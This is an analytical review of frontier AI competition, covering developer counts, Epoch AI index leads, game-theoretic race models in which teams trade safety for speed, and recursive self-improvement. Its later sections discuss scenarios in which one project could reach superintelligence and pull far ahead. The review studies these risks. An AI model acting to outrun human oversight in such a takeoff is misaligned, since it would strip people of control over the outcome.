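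Staff figures are rougher. Epoch AI (2025) reported that by September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each had thousands of full-time employees, though still far fewer than Google DeepMind. It warns that the totals are not directly comparable, because OpenAI's includes support staff whose counterparts at Google work outside DeepMind. Even so, staff numbers have clearly grown since 2020, when that year's survey needed no band above 50 people. Any effective number based on staff would now depend almost entirely on a few companies with thousands of employees each.

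### Did the number of developers move before progress did?

The Capabilities Index can be used for a small test of the indicator. Epoch AI's latest estimate is that the best score rose by 6 points a year among models without built-in reasoning and has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. That month, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. An earlier Epoch AI analysis estimated that progress sped up by 90% in April 2024. The change also appears in most other measures, but not in one of the four that Epoch AI examined, which is based on unusual coding tasks.

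The September copy of the index also makes it possible to count how many developers were close to the best model at earlier dates:

| Date | Best score | Within 5 points | Within 10 points | Within 15 points | Rise in best score over the next six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | 126.2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.0 |
| End of 2023 | 126.2 | 1 | 6 | 10 | 3.8 |
| Mid-2024 | 130.0 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 12.7 |
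| End of 2024 | 142.7 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 4.8 |
| Mid-2025 | 147.5 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 7.6 |
| End of 2025 | 155.1 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 7.4 |
| Mid-2026 | 162.5 | 2 | 5 | 10 | |
| 1 September 2026 | 162.5 | 2 | 8 | 11 | |

The data seem at first to support the indicator. The number of developers within ten points of the best score rose from one to eight in the year before reasoning models arrived. Over the six half-years with a known outcome, the correlation between that number and the subsequent rise in the best score is 0.90.

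Most of this apparent link between the number of developers and later improvement probably comes from the way the count works, because the leader's score affects both. When the leader has a strong model early, fewer rivals are within ten points and less improvement is left for the following months. OpenAI's release of o1 on 17 December 2024 created much of the apparent link for that period. Counting on 30 November instead of 31 December changes the number of developers from four to six, and the rise over the next six months from 4.8 points to 10.4.

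The count grew up to mid-2024 because the best models barely improved, which gave rivals time to catch up. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and the best model almost a year later scored only 0.3 points higher.

The correlation falls to 0.69 with a 15-point cut-off, and it almost disappears without the first half-year, when the index had few models. Six observations and one acceleration are too few to distinguish a useful warning from a coincidence, because any quantity that rose once between 2023 and 2024 would appear to have predicted the change.

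The compute count is no better as a test. It rose from three developers to 11 during 2024, roughly when progress accelerated, but it is cumulative, so it could not have fallen. Company founding dates are closer to the advance signal a forecaster would have wanted, since xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot all began in 2023, before the acceleration. However, they began after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 had shown investors what language models could do, so they may have been founded in response to progress that was already public.

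From GPT-4 to September 2026, 18 models in turn held the best score on the index. OpenAI made 13 of them, Anthropic three and Google two. None came from a company founded after 2021, so removing every newer developer from the table would not change the line of best scores or its acceleration. The newcomers could still have contributed indirectly, by publishing methods that the leaders adopted or by pushing them to spend more and release sooner. How much of the leaders' progress came from that pressure can't be determined from the scores.

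## Race models in which the number of teams changes the risk

Newcomers that never take the lead could still make AI more dangerous if they push the leaders to move faster and check their work less. Theorists study this pressure with race models, in which each team decides how much safety to give up for a better chance of winning. In most of these models, adding teams increases the danger, but the result depends on what the teams know, who can cause a disaster, and whether a new team brings its own resources.

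### A race between similar teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out the model from which much of the later work starts. They wrote it at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, and a journal version followed in 2016. In the model, n teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ with every value equally likely, and each chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Then

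score = c − s,

and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The other teams' precautions make no difference to the outcome.

The parameter µ sets how much ability counts compared with recklessness. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score. If µ is 0.5, the weakest team can therefore take no precautions and beat a fully careful team of the highest ability. If µ is 10, the weakest team would lose by a wide margin even without precautions.

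The other parameter is enmity, e. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that giving every team 0 in a disaster assumes that the disaster affects all of them equally.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All of them then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. This has two effects:

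- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s − s(1 − e), which is se, so the gain is ε × se/µ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now more likely by ε to cause a disaster. The loss is ε/n.

In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so s = µ/(en) and

probability of disaster = 1 − µ/(en)

as long as µ is below en. If µ is at least en, every team chooses full safety and the risk is zero.

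The number of teams matters because of the second effect. A team with many rivals will probably lose whatever it does, so it rarely suffers the consequences of its own carelessness, but it gains just as much from cutting corners. If e and µ are both 1, the risk is 50% with two teams and 80% with five.

In this model, almost all the effect of the number of teams comes from the first few serious competitors. With the same settings, going from two teams to three raises the risk from 50% to 67%, while going from 70 to 72, the change in the number of projects between 2017 and 2020, raises it by about 0.04 percentage points.

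### What the teams know about each other

In the second version of the model, each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals'. Abler teams can afford to be more careful, and each chooses

s = x / T, where T = 1 + e(n − 1),

until s reaches 1. The probability of disaster is then

1 − µn / ((n + 1)T) if µ is below T,

T^n / ((n + 1)µ^n) if µ is at least T.

In the first line µ is multiplied by n, and in the second T and µ are raised to the power n.

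In the third version, every team knows every capability. The ablest team wins, but it has to cut its safety enough that the second-best team has no reason to try to overtake it. If the gap between the two is Δ, the winner chooses s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. The probability of disaster is

1 − µ / (e(n + 1)) if µ is below e,

1 − µ / (e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)^(n+1) / (e(n + 1)µ^n) if µ is at least e.

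With n random draws between 0 and µ, the average gap between the highest and second highest is µ/(n + 1), which is a third of the range for two teams and a sixth for five. Extra teams raise the risk here because they make a close second place more likely.

Armstrong and colleagues plot curves instead of giving figures, but their formulas yield the following probabilities of disaster:

| Enmity and µ | What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
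|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, µ = 1 | nothing | 50% | 80% |
| | own capability | 67% | 83% |
| | all capabilities | 67% | 83% |
| e = 0.5, µ = 1 | nothing | 0% | 60% |
| | own capability | 56% | 72% |
| | all capabilities | 42% | 67% |
| e = 0.5, µ = 6 | nothing | 0% | 0% |
| | own capability | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| | all capabilities | 8.1% | 18.7% |

In every case, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, meaning that true information does harm. In 2013 they thought AI research was close to this safest case, because organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI was or which route would lead to it. That is less true in 2026, when companies can compare their models on public benchmarks. According to the model, better measurement would have raised the risk even if the number of developers had stayed the same.

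### When more teams are safer

One row of the table goes against the usual pattern. When teams know only their own capability and µ is 6, five teams are about four times as safe as two.

In this version, a team takes risks only if its capability is below T. With e at 0.5, T is 1.5 for two teams and 3 for five, so extra rivals make a team of any given capability less careful. But the most capable team wins, and it takes risks only if all the teams are below T. The probability of that is (1.5/6)², or 6.3%, for two teams and (3/6)⁵, or 3.1%, for five. In those cases, the average risk is a third with two teams and a sixth with five, because the most capable of five teams tends to be closer to T. Multiplying the probability by the average risk gives the 2.1% and 0.5% in the table.

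When µ is 1, every team is below T and so takes some risk. Adding three teams raises the winner's average capability only from 0.67 to 0.83, while T doubles, so the winner is less careful on balance.

With e at 0.5, a race between two teams and a race between five carry the same risk, about 5%, when µ is about 3.8. With e at 1, they carry the same risk, 2.5%, when µ is about 7.3. In both cases, going from two teams to five lowers the risk only when the race is already fairly safe.

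The formulas also show that five teams are safer than two at every value of µ if enmity is below 1/11. Armstrong and colleagues seem to have missed this exception, since they write that extra teams will certainly make things worse when capability counts for little. With e at 0.05 and µ at 1, for example, the risk is 37% for two teams and 31% for five. Teams with so little enmity race mainly to stop a less careful rival from winning. Extra teams barely change how careful each one is, but they make it more likely that the winner is capable enough to be careful. Companies with that little enmity might agree not to race, so the case may not matter much in practice.

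Fitzgerald and colleagues cited this model in their 2020 survey without mentioning that extra teams can sometimes reduce the risk. That is a reasonable simplification for a policy-maker, because Armstrong and colleagues say that dividing teams would help only in very specific situations, and only if the divided teams forgot each other's capabilities.

### What this race leaves out

Nobody has measured µ or e for AI companies, so the percentages are useful only for comparison. The model also doesn't specify when the first team finishes, so it can't show whether more teams would bring AGI sooner.

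In the model, all teams draw their capability from the same range, whereas a few of the projects in the surveys were many times larger than the rest. When all capabilities are public, only the gap between the top two teams matters, so adding 50 projects with no chance of coming second would not change the risk. The n in the formulas is therefore closer to the number of serious contenders than to a survey total.

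The number of teams is also fixed, so no team enters because the prize has grown or leaves because it has run out of money. Nor can any government punish carelessness. *To regulate or not* (2019) models teams that tend to copy successful strategies, and adds a chance that unsafe teams are found out. In this model, a larger group needs regulation under a wider range of conditions because it is more likely to include at least one unsafe team, which then wins. If each team independently had a 20% chance of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe team would be 36% with two teams and 67% with five.

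The most doubtful assumption is probably that safety work always slows development. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) supports the milder claim that a company may lose market share to less cautious rivals if it delays a release for more testing. But some safety work also improves a product. For example, training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it easier to sell.

The model can be changed to allow for safety work that also adds capability. Suppose that each unit of safety adds β units of capability, so that a team's score is c − (1 − β)s. This has the same effect as dividing µ by (1 − β). With e and µ at 1 and no information, raising β from 0 to 0.5 lowers the risk from 80% to 60% for five teams and from 50% to zero for two. If β reaches 1, safety no longer lowers a team's score, and the number of teams stops affecting the risk. The danger of having many teams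 therefore depends partly on how much of the work that makes AI safe also makes it more capable.

### How many teams would enter

Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, try to explain the number of teams instead of assuming it. Their model, published in a journal in 2019, is an all-pay contest, in which every entrant pays but only one can win. If a team invests x and its rivals invest X in total, its probability of winning is

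p = a × x / (b + x + X).

Here a is the highest probability of success that the team's technology allows, and b is the difficulty of the research. When b is large, a team may fail even without rivals. The prize is worth 1, and each unit of investment costs c.

Each team tries to maximise its chance of winning, as long as it expects at least to break even. That condition is p ≥ cx, which simplifies to

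x + X ≤ a/c − b.

Naudé and Dimitri call the right-hand side the team's competition coefficient, ρ. A team keeps investing until the total investment by all teams reaches its own ρ. The team with the highest ρ can continue after the others have stopped, so in equilibrium it invests ρ and the others invest nothing. If no team has a positive ρ, none enters the race.

A modest cost advantage can leave only one team in the race. Suppose two teams both have a = 0.5 and b = 2, but the first pays 0.1 for each unit of investment and the second pays 0.125. Their coefficients are 3 and 2. The first team invests 3 units, has a 30% chance of building AGI and breaks even on average. The second stays out because, with the first team investing 3 units, even a small investment of its own would lose money on average.

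If several teams tie for the highest ρ, they can all take part, but their combined investment is still ρ. Ten teams identical to the first would together invest 3 units and have a 30% chance of success, the same as one team alone. In this model the number of teams doesn't indicate how likely AGI is, which depends on the prize, the cost and the difficulty. Doubling the prize in the example would raise the investment from 3 units to 8 and the chance of success to 40%.

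A larger number of teams can coincide with a lower chance of AGI. Naudé and Dimitri consider what happens if the stronger team aims to make a profit rather than to win the race. In the example, it would then invest 0.8 units, and the weaker team would enter and invest 1.2. The number of teams rises from one to two, total investment falls from 3 units to 2, and the probability that somebody builds AGI falls from 30% to 25%.

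They concluded from their result and the difficulty of AGI that the number of competing teams was unlikely ever to be very large, and they put the number of serious contenders at about half a dozen. That estimate has held up quite well. Eight developers were within ten points of the best model on Epoch AI's index in September 2026, and two were within five. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) lists six signatories of that month's White House accord on AI safety, including Nvidia, which is mainly a chip company.

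The reasons behind the forecast have held up less well. Naudé and Dimitri argued that few teams were competing because Amazon, IBM and Google dominated American patent applications in fields such as machine learning, but only Google is among the eight. Taken strictly, the model predicts a single team unless others have exactly the same coefficient, yet several companies are spending billions of dollars a year. The estimate of "about half a dozen" was a judgement about the industry in 2018 and doesn't follow from the equations.

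Later in the paper, Naudé and Dimitri add a second prize for a result that falls short of AGI but still has commercial value, and find that it increases investment. Sales of language models look like such a prize, so this version of the model may explain more about the current race. If the first team in the example could also win a second prize worth a fifth as much, with its chance of winning that prize capped at 50%, it would invest 4 units instead of 3, and its chance of AGI would rise to 33%. Companies could therefore invest more without becoming more confident about AGI.

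They also propose taxing the winner more heavily the less friendly its AGI is. In the example, an expected tax of 60% would keep the first team out. The government would have to be able to measure how friendly an AGI is and still collect money from the owner of a dangerous one, which seems hard to count on.

### Luck, and whether rivals can see each other

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between two states in which luck also matters. A state's chance of winning depends on its lead in score multiplied by m, called decisiveness. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if m is 1, 65% if m is 6 and 99% if m is 50.

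This changes whether public or private knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous. In the plotted case, with enmity at 0.9 and µ at 1.44, public knowledge is more dangerous when m is above about 6 and safer when m is below that. Most of the danger under public knowledge comes from close races, and two close rivals soon become more careful if small shortcuts no longer decide the winner. When capabilities are private, much of the danger comes from weak teams that take risks because they expect to be behind, and luck gives those teams more chances to win.

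They expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, and low when researchers still have to search for an idea that works. If AGI mainly requires larger versions of today's systems, the original warning about public information may apply. If it requires an unpredictable discovery, openness about capabilities could reduce the risk.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate private information with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about missile production, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 while the Soviet Union had four. The paper uses four such cases, one for each combination of public or private information and a large or small gap. They illustrate the argument but can't test it, because they are few and were hand-picked.

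A wider gap between the leader and its rivals can also either raise or lower the risk. In the public version of the original model, a wider gap is always safer, because the leader has less to fear. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that can deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. A trailing state holds back if the rivalry is moderate or if the state is not very capable. But according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary, a wider gap raises the risk when enmity is high. The difference seems to arise because this model lets the trailing state deploy something dangerous while it is still behind, whereas only the winner deploys in the original model. A related paper, *The IAEA Solution*, considers a bargain in which the leader shares other discoveries if the laggard stays out of one kind of technology. When the rewards for leading are high,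 this bargain prevents a race only for some sizes of gap.

In all these models, information means knowledge of what rivals can do. Knowing what rivals are doing may have the opposite effect. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models firms that advance over time and share the risk of a disaster caused by the most advanced AI. When that risk is high compared with profits, each firm prefers to stop if and only if its rivals do. If firms can't reliably see whether the others have stopped, they enter a war of attrition, in which each holds out in the hope that the others will give up first. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their level of safety only once, so they can't respond to a rival that slows down.

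*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies two firms that choose their speed at every moment while safety research advances at a steady pace. The firms can race forever when the danger is low, but not when it is high enough. At intermediate levels of danger, they can either race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. In one equilibrium, firms that are level with each other pause if they are slightly ahead of what safety research can handle, but race if they are far ahead of it. A race remains possible even if safety research advances almost as fast as the firms' maximum speed. Both outcomes can occur with two firms, so counting firms would not distinguish the dangerous outcome from the safe one.

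### Who can cause the disaster

Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) compares this with the assumption that any competitor's AI could. For example, if each team has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, independently of the others, the risk is 10% for any number of teams when only the winner's AI is dangerous. When every team's AI is dangerous, the risk is 19% with two teams and 41% with five.

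That increase requires no change in behaviour, but teams may also become less careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the losing state's precautions count towards overall safety. Each state then bears all the delay from its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit, so both take fewer. In the version where states know nothing about capabilities, with enmity at 0.9 and both states' precautions counting equally, the chosen level of safety is 55% of what it would otherwise be, provided that the original level was below the maximum.

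In the original model's exception, more teams could be safer because the most capable of many teams was likely to be careful. This depends on only the winner being able to cause a disaster. If careless losers can also cause one, a more capable winner helps much less.

### Teams that add resources and teams that divide them

Gan's model is one of the few in which the number of laboratories changes how fast AI develops. It covers a takeoff period, from an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. A laboratory that reaches the end of this period early is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory ruins all of them.

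A laboratory will accept another month of delay only if the delay removes enough danger. The amount it requires is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The first term grows with N because each laboratory counts only its own share of the danger that its speed adds. The second grows because more rivals mean more chances to take the prize from someone else.

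| Laboratories | Required reduction in danger per month of delay | Computing power used for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Adding a fifth laboratory changes neither the length of takeoff nor the risk, because research is already at its upper limit with four. If the laboratories instead followed a common rule that maximised their joint value, takeoff would last 69 months and the probability of catastrophe would be 6%.

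The row for three laboratories is an assumption. Gan takes the 18 months and 75% in that row from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets κ so that three laboratories devote half their computing power to capability research. The other rows show how the outcome changes when the number of laboratories differs from three, so they are not independent estimates of the danger.

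Each new laboratory in this table also brings its own computing power, and Gan assumes that total danger stays the same if all of them work at the same pace. He also calculates a version in which each laboratory adds a fixed amount of danger. Each laboratory's incentive to race then peaks when there are three, and is the same with five as with two. Total risk still rises with each laboratory he adds, from one to five, because more of them are running dangerous systems. Researchers studying how laboratories behave could therefore see them becoming more careful while the overall danger grew.

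Publishing research findings could remove the effect of the number of laboratories. If every laboratory in Gan's model immediately publishes all its findings on capability, none can get ahead of the others. Each also bears the full danger that its research adds, because its findings move every laboratory forward. The laboratories therefore slow to the pace of the common rule, however many there are. Gan notes that delaying publication or keeping some research private would bring back part of the contest, and that foreign rivals, which the model leaves out, could also read the findings.

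*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a fixed pool of resources divided among firms, each of which splits its share between speed and safety. In the model, when there are more firms, more of the pool goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

The earlier calculation found that dividing the world's AI chips delayed AGI because it assumed that AGI needs one very large training run. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues look at the industry's total speed, to which every firm contributes, so dividing the chips causes no such delay. Splitting the industry could therefore hasten or delay AGI, depending on whether progress comes from the combined work of many firms or from the largest single project.

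They also find a critical number of firms. Below it, a firm expects to gain from achieving AGI, but above it, firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of disaster also changes direction at the critical number. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer, because firms may spend part of them on safety. A rule that limits computing power could therefore reduce the risk when there are many firms but increase it when there are few.

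### Competition that makes firms more careful

In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that firms may release AI too early when there is an advantage in being first, particularly if their systems are technically similar. But a firm may also delay its release to learn from its rivals' experience, and then too few firms enter. Waiting in this way helps only if the other firms can survive a rival's failure and learn from it. That is plausible for a faulty product, but not for the kind of disaster that Armstrong and colleagues had in mind, which ends the race for everyone.

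*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) finds that competition among the businesses that buy access to a model generally increases spending on safety. Its main analysis has a single provider, which can charge more for a safer model because its customers bear some of the costs of unsafe AI. An increase in the number of AI companies could therefore have opposite effects depending on whether the new ones build models or buy access to them. The argument is weaker where the harm falls on people who are neither the provider nor its customers, which is the case for many potential harms from AI, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

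## How close the leading developers are and what that says about sudden change

A close rival may push the leading developer to cut corners, but it also limits how long the leader can keep a breakthrough to itself. Some writers therefore see a crowded field as a reason to expect gradual change, or at least change that no single developer controls. Others think one small team could still pull far ahead.

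### Many small steps or one large one

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether one AI project could overtake the rest of the world on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2008. Hanson expected machine intelligence to come from many small improvements and much accumulated knowledge, like most technologies. He thought no team could produce more than a fraction of these alone, so teams that copied, bought and shared would outgrow a team that kept to itself. In his view, one project could overtake the rest only if a single, unusually large innovation was decisive and nobody else obtained it.

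Yudkowsky thought such an innovation was quite plausible. Human and chimpanzee brains share most of their design, yet only humans build rockets, so a modest design change can apparently increase ability enormously. He also expected recursive self-improvement, which he compared to a nuclear pile. The reaction dies out if each fission causes slightly less than one further fission, but keeps growing if each causes slightly more. A team that crossed the equivalent threshold a little before its rivals could be far ahead by the time they reached it.

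The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one, because when many people are looking for profitable improvements, few large gains stay unexploited for long. He thought the comparison with the jump from chimpanzees to humans was misleading because evolution never selected chimpanzees for technology, whereas developers constantly test whether their systems are useful. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, though even that would be extraordinarily fast by historical standards.

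As in the search for a missing idea, extra projects strengthen Christiano's argument only if they try different approaches. Having many projects is also stronger evidence that no single developer will dominate than that takeoff won't be fast, because a dozen companies could all speed up together.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014), compares the length of the leading project's lead with the length of the takeoff. If takeoff lasts days, the leader will probably finish before anyone else starts. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time. For anything in between, the outcome depends on how far apart the projects are.

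### The expected gap between first and second

Suppose that n independent projects each have a hazard rate h of building AGI. Once one succeeds, n − 1 remain, with a combined hazard of (n − 1)h, so

expected gap between first and second = 1 / ((n − 1)h).

With h at 10% a year, the expected gap is five years for three projects and one year for eleven. With eleven projects, half of all gaps would be shorter than about eight months, and about 8% would be shorter than one month.

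Under this formula, the expected wait for the first success is 1/(nh), which is always shorter than the expected gap between the first success and the second. If eight independent projects would take five years on average to produce the first AGI, the second would follow an average of 5.7 years later. The gap is this long because the formula assumes that a project's past work doesn't improve its chance of success, so when the first project succeeds, its rivals are no closer than they were at the start.

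Real developers read the same papers and hire one another's staff, and a working system shows everyone else that the goal is possible. To include copying, suppose that the winning method leaks after a time L and that every rival can use it immediately. Then

expected gap = (1 − e^(−(n − 1)hL)) / ((n − 1)h).

If the method leaks after six months, the expected gap is 5.7 months for three projects and 4.7 months for eleven. The extra eight projects shorten the gap by one month, compared with four years when nothing leaks, so the speed of copying matters far more than the number of projects.

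Copying can take much longer than this. Soviet spies had supplied detailed information about the design of the American atomic bomb, but the Soviet Union still had to build the factories, and it tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the Americans. A developer that learns how to train an AGI may similarly lack the chips to do it.

The gap can also be longer when projects are unequal in strength. If the leader has a hazard rate of 50% a year and ten small rivals have 1% each, the expected gap between the leader's success and the first rival's is ten years, even though the field has eleven projects.

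### How long a lead has lasted

OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the Capabilities Index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI counts 17 more leading models from February 2024 to June 2026, which stayed at the top for a median of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 held the longest of these leads, at 98 days.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes this as the lead changing hands 17 times, but often one OpenAI model overtook another. Only five of the 18 leading models on the September copy of the index came from other companies, and one of those five still led. The lead therefore passed from one company to another at most nine times, which would put those changes about three and a half months apart on average.

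The time a rival needs to catch up is a better measure of a company's lead. Epoch AI gives the first two intervals below, and the others follow from its scores and release dates.

| Leading model | Released | First match from another company | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus | 352 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 103 |
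| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 84 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 47 |

Since GPT-4, rivals have needed between three weeks and three and a half months to match these models. Several of the matches are within the margin of error. The last one appears in the September copy of the index, where Fable 5 is 0.8 points ahead, but not in an earlier copy, where it is 0.3 points behind. Epoch AI says that counting only statistically significant changes would moderately lengthen several leads.

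Other developers are further behind. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points, between January and May 2026. In October 2025, the average lag was three months. These figures are rough, because gaining eight points would take about seven months at the recent rate of progress. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and the lag has ranged from four to 14 months. A government worried about a foreign rival therefore faces quite a different gap from a company worried about a domestic one.

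The gaps look smaller when people compare answers directly. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026) reports scores from Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers. In March 2026 Anthropic scored 1,503, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481, with Alibaba at 1,449 and DeepSeek at 1,424. Arena's scale works like chess ratings, so Anthropic's model would beat OpenAI's in about 53% of votes and DeepSeek's in about 61%. But xAI, second in these votes, was about nine points behind the leader on Epoch AI's index the following month. Users may not notice the differences that matter most on hard tasks.

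These short leads fit Hanson's and Christiano's view, in which developers copy each other's ideas and progress steadily, better than Yudkowsky's view, in which a lone team pulls ahead. They do not refute Yudkowsky, because his argument is about what happens once AI does much of the research.

### The same lead at a higher speed

Suppose that one company follows exactly the same path as another, seven weeks behind. The faster both progress, the larger the difference in ability that this seven-week lag produces. At the recent rate of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, the difference is about two points. At ten times that rate, it would be about 19 points, which is more than the best score rose between August 2025 and September 2026. As a rough rule, five points double the length of task a model can complete, so the leader would go from completing tasks 1.3 times as long as the follower's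 to completing tasks about 14 times as long.

In a similar example from Bostrom, a project takes nine months to get from human-level AI to a crossover point, after which the AI contributes most of its own further improvement, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. A rival follows six months behind. When the leader finishes in month 12, the rival is still three months short of the crossover point. The lead is still six months, but the leader now has a superintelligence, while the rival's system is still being improved mostly by people.

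Whether AI research could speed up that much depends on how strongly each improvement helps to produce the next. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, break this feedback loop into three steps:

- more capable AI increases the amount of effective research effort
- more research effort makes algorithms more efficient, so that training needs less compute
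- more efficient algorithms produce more capable AI.

If the strengths of the three steps multiply to more than 1, progress keeps accelerating even when the number of people and chips stays fixed, as in Yudkowsky's nuclear pile. If the product is below 1, progress slows unless people and chips are added.

They estimate the second step at about 1, because efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. For the third step, they estimate that a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to a model's score on Epoch AI's index. The first step therefore reaches its threshold if each extra point increases research effort by about 15% (1/6.5).

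Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence on the first step. The closest is a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025, when such tools had no clear effect, and May 2026, when Claude Opus 4.8 came out. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is too high. If the true gain were twofold, it would be about 4% a point.

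But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come during the last eight points, the return over those points would be about 19%, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect that the return has been increasing and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

A feedback loop below the threshold can still speed up progress substantially. At 9% a point, the product of the three steps is about 0.56, so each improvement leads to a further 0.56 of an improvement, which leads to about 0.32 more, and so on. The total is 1 / (1 − 0.56), or about 2.3 times the original improvement. Cunningham and colleagues do not make this calculation, but their model implies that AI could more than double the pace of algorithmic progress without starting a self-sustaining acceleration, as long as companies keep adding people and chips.

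The acceleration might also be brief. Suppose that two steps each account for half the compute used to train a model, and that AI cuts the compute needed for one of them by 90%. The total falls by 45%. Eliminating that step entirely would reduce the total by only 50%, so further progress would depend on the other step. AI researchers may also run short of chips for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research compute in 2024 on work other than final training runs. If chips are the bottleneck, a company with better AI researchers but fewer chips than its rivals could not get far ahead.

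Progress could also speed up mainly in tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as coding and mathematics. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrower acceleration is more likely in the near term. A company could then have a huge lead in writing efficient code but only a small one in running a business or planning a scientific programme.

### How much AI has sped up research at Anthropic

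In September 2026 Anthropic published a measure of how much of its research and development Claude does. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. At AL3, AI does large chunks of the work under close direction, and at AL4, Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. The company based the ratings on internal records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*.

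The share of work that AI leads does not show how much faster Anthropic is moving. If Claude takes over a quarter of the tasks but everyone still waits for the same experiments to finish, the pace may hardly change. Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had significantly sped up its research, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled the pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

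In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The conclusion relied on a small, coarse staff survey, and the argument did not account for the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI fully automated it.

METR then examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. Its report of 5 November 2026, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, goes beyond the August assessment. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It attributes most of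 the acceleration to AI, mainly to AI that assists people rather than working alone.

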